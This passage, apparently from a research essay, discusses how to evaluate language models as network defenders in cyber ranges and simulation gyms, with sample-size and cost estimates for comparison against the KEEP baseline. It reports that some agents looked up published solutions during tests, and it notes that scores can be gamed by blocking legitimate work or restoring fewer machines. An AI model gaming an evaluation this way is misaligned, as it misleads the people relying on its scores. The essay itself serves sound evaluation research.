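The alternative is to put a defender on the range. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), using language models as both attacker and defender. The attacker had an entry point and a set of objectives, and the defender hardened machines, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. Both worked on real software in virtual machines.

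The team tried deploying the defender on one machine at a critical point in the network, on every machine separately, and on a management host with full control of all the others. In two scenarios, with 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the best of these deployments. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of hosts it compromised fell from 16 to zero. A corporate network was harder to protect. The attacker still got in when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending, but it progressed about a third as fast and compromised 45 percent fewer hosts.

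Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organization's own hardware. In the benchmark that included the 6-host and 30-host scenarios, it captured no flags when attacking but protected them as well as Opus 4.6 did when defending. An attack score is therefore a poor substitute for a defense score. On the corporate network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender.

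A gym could easily miss that failure, because its defender can misjudge which host to restore but can't lose its own access through a badly written command. The range results also have gaps. Their main measures are flags captured and hosts taken over, so a defender that blocked all legitimate work could still do well. Some of the team work for a company that sells cyber ranges and has an interest in showing that ranges need defenders. Some agents also looked up published solutions during the tests, so ranges don't automatically solve the problem of public scenarios.

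Frydman and colleagues use real software but keep more of a gym's control. In their system, COHORT, language models propose a change to the network, such as a new firewall rule, and write the commands for it. COHORT runs the same scripted attack before and after the change, on an emulated network with the firmware of real firewalls and routers. It rejects any change that cuts off local or internet connections. With GPT-5.4 mini, 46.7 percent of the proposed changes hindered the attack and kept the network connected, compared with 10.7 percent when a single agent did all the work.

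Running the same attack twice makes it clear that the change caused the difference, so Frydman and colleagues exclude attackers that adapt. Their connection check is a local ping and a web request, so a firewall rule that broke the payroll system could still pass.

Defended ranges test skills closer to the ones that matter, but gyms allow more precise comparisons. A developer could use a gym to screen models first. If a model keeps restoring healthy servers in Challenge 4, that problem is worth fixing before anyone gives the model control of virtual machines or an office network.

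### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new language model defends a Challenge 4 network better than KEEP does. All five defenders use the model, through an adapter like the one that Castro and colleagues built. The evaluator should correct the known weaknesses of that setup:

- The adapter asks for an action only when a defender is free.
- Each request includes earlier alerts that nobody has dealt with.
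- The instructions explain every penalty, including the one for Restore.
- The log counts refusals and unreadable replies separately from decisions to wait.

The model and KEEP then play the same set of randomly generated networks. For each network, the evaluator subtracts KEEP's score from the model's, which gives one paired difference. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, the number of episodes needed for a 95 percent interval of plus or minus *h* points is

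*n* = (1.96*s* / *h*)²

Two runs of KEEP indicate how large *s* might be. Rice and colleagues estimated how much KEEP's random choices change its score against the stock attacker, and their estimate gives an *s* of 59.39 × √2, or about 84 points. For individual pairs of runs, *s* ranges from about 62 to 101 points. The table shows what an interval of plus or minus 10 points would then require. The last column assumes that all five defenders make a decision at each of the 500 steps.

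| Standard deviation of the differences | Paired episodes | Decisions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 148 | 370,000 |
| 84 | 271 | 678,000 |
| 101 | 392 | 980,000 |
| 454 (KEEP against Wrecker) | 7,915 | 19.8 million |

With an interval of this width, an assessment could detect a gap like the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Against Wrecker, 10 points is an unrealistic target, but the differences worth finding are also larger, and an interval of plus or minus 50 points would need only 317 episodes.

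The real number of requests would be lower, because busy defenders don't need to make decisions. In one set of supervised games against Wrecker, KEEP's defenders were busy 38.5 percent of the time. If the language model's defenders were busy as often, the range of 370,000 to 980,000 decisions would shrink to about 230,000 to 600,000.

At an assumed 1,000 tokens per decision, the full range is 370 to 980 million tokens, as many as 5 to 13 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy use. At the same average price per token, the test would cost roughly $850 to $2,250. A model that reasons at length before every move could use ten times as many tokens. Repetition in the simulator is cheap for KEEP, but much less so for a frontier model.

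The language model's scores may also vary more than KEEP's. In the tests by Castro and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a standard deviation of about 500 points across five attackers. If the paired differences varied that much, an interval of plus or minus 10 points would take about 9,600 episodes. But GPT-4o-mini scored about 2,000 points below the trained team. An interval of plus or minus 100 points is precise enough for a gap that large, and would take fewer than 100 episodes. It therefore makes sense to run a pilot of perhaps 30 episodes before choosing the precision. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

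To reduce the cost of the test, the evaluator could ask the model to write the defender's program instead of consulting it at every step. Masukawa and colleagues did this for attackers in Trident, where one language model plans a strategy and another turns it into code. The defender's program could then play thousands of episodes without further requests to the model. This would test whether the model can design a defense, but not how it responds to a new alert. A model would also score better if it remembered the published descriptions of the winning rules.

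In either version, the evaluator can check for memorization by rerunning the test with the zones, hosts and actions renamed and the instructions reworded. The game would be the same, so a clear drop in the model's score would suggest that it had relied on recognizing Challenge 4.

The evaluator should compare the model with a set of hand-written rules and with its own previous version, as well as with KEEP. The rules would show whether the task needs a language model, and the previous version would show whether the new one has improved. The evaluator should also use at least one attacker whose script has never been public, though each additional attacker requires another full set of episodes.

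### What would a result show?

Suppose the new model beats KEEP by 30 points, plus or minus 10. This would support only the claim that, on networks generated by Challenge 4 and against the stock attacker, the model with these instructions loses 20 to 40 fewer points per episode than the released KEEP. Since KEEP loses about 77 points per episode to penalties for Restores, the model could get this result by restoring fewer machines, without stopping any more attacks. The evaluator would therefore have to report the number of Restores and the time the attacker spent on each kind of host alongside the score.

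The claim would not extend to other attackers. KEEP did far worse against Wrecker, and a language model might lose its advantage if the attacker changed in a similar way.

The result also wouldn't show that the model gives defenders a net advantage in the real world. Even inside the gym, whether defenders gain an advantage can depend on the penalties. In the invented example with two models on each side, the defender was 50 points worse off after both sides upgraded. If the older defender had used 40 Restores against the older attacker, and the newer defender 120 against the newer attacker, then removing the 1-point penalty for each Restore would change the scores to −260 and −230. The defender would then be 30 points better off after the upgrades.

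Outside the gym, the balance also depends on who gets access to the model, how quickly organizations install patches, and whether they let a program switch off their machines. An evaluator can't subtract a gym score from the number of steps a model completes on The Last Ones, because the two have no common unit. A poor gym score wouldn't show that a model is useless for defense, because the model might still find and fix the vulnerability before the attacker arrives, which Challenge 4 can't reward.
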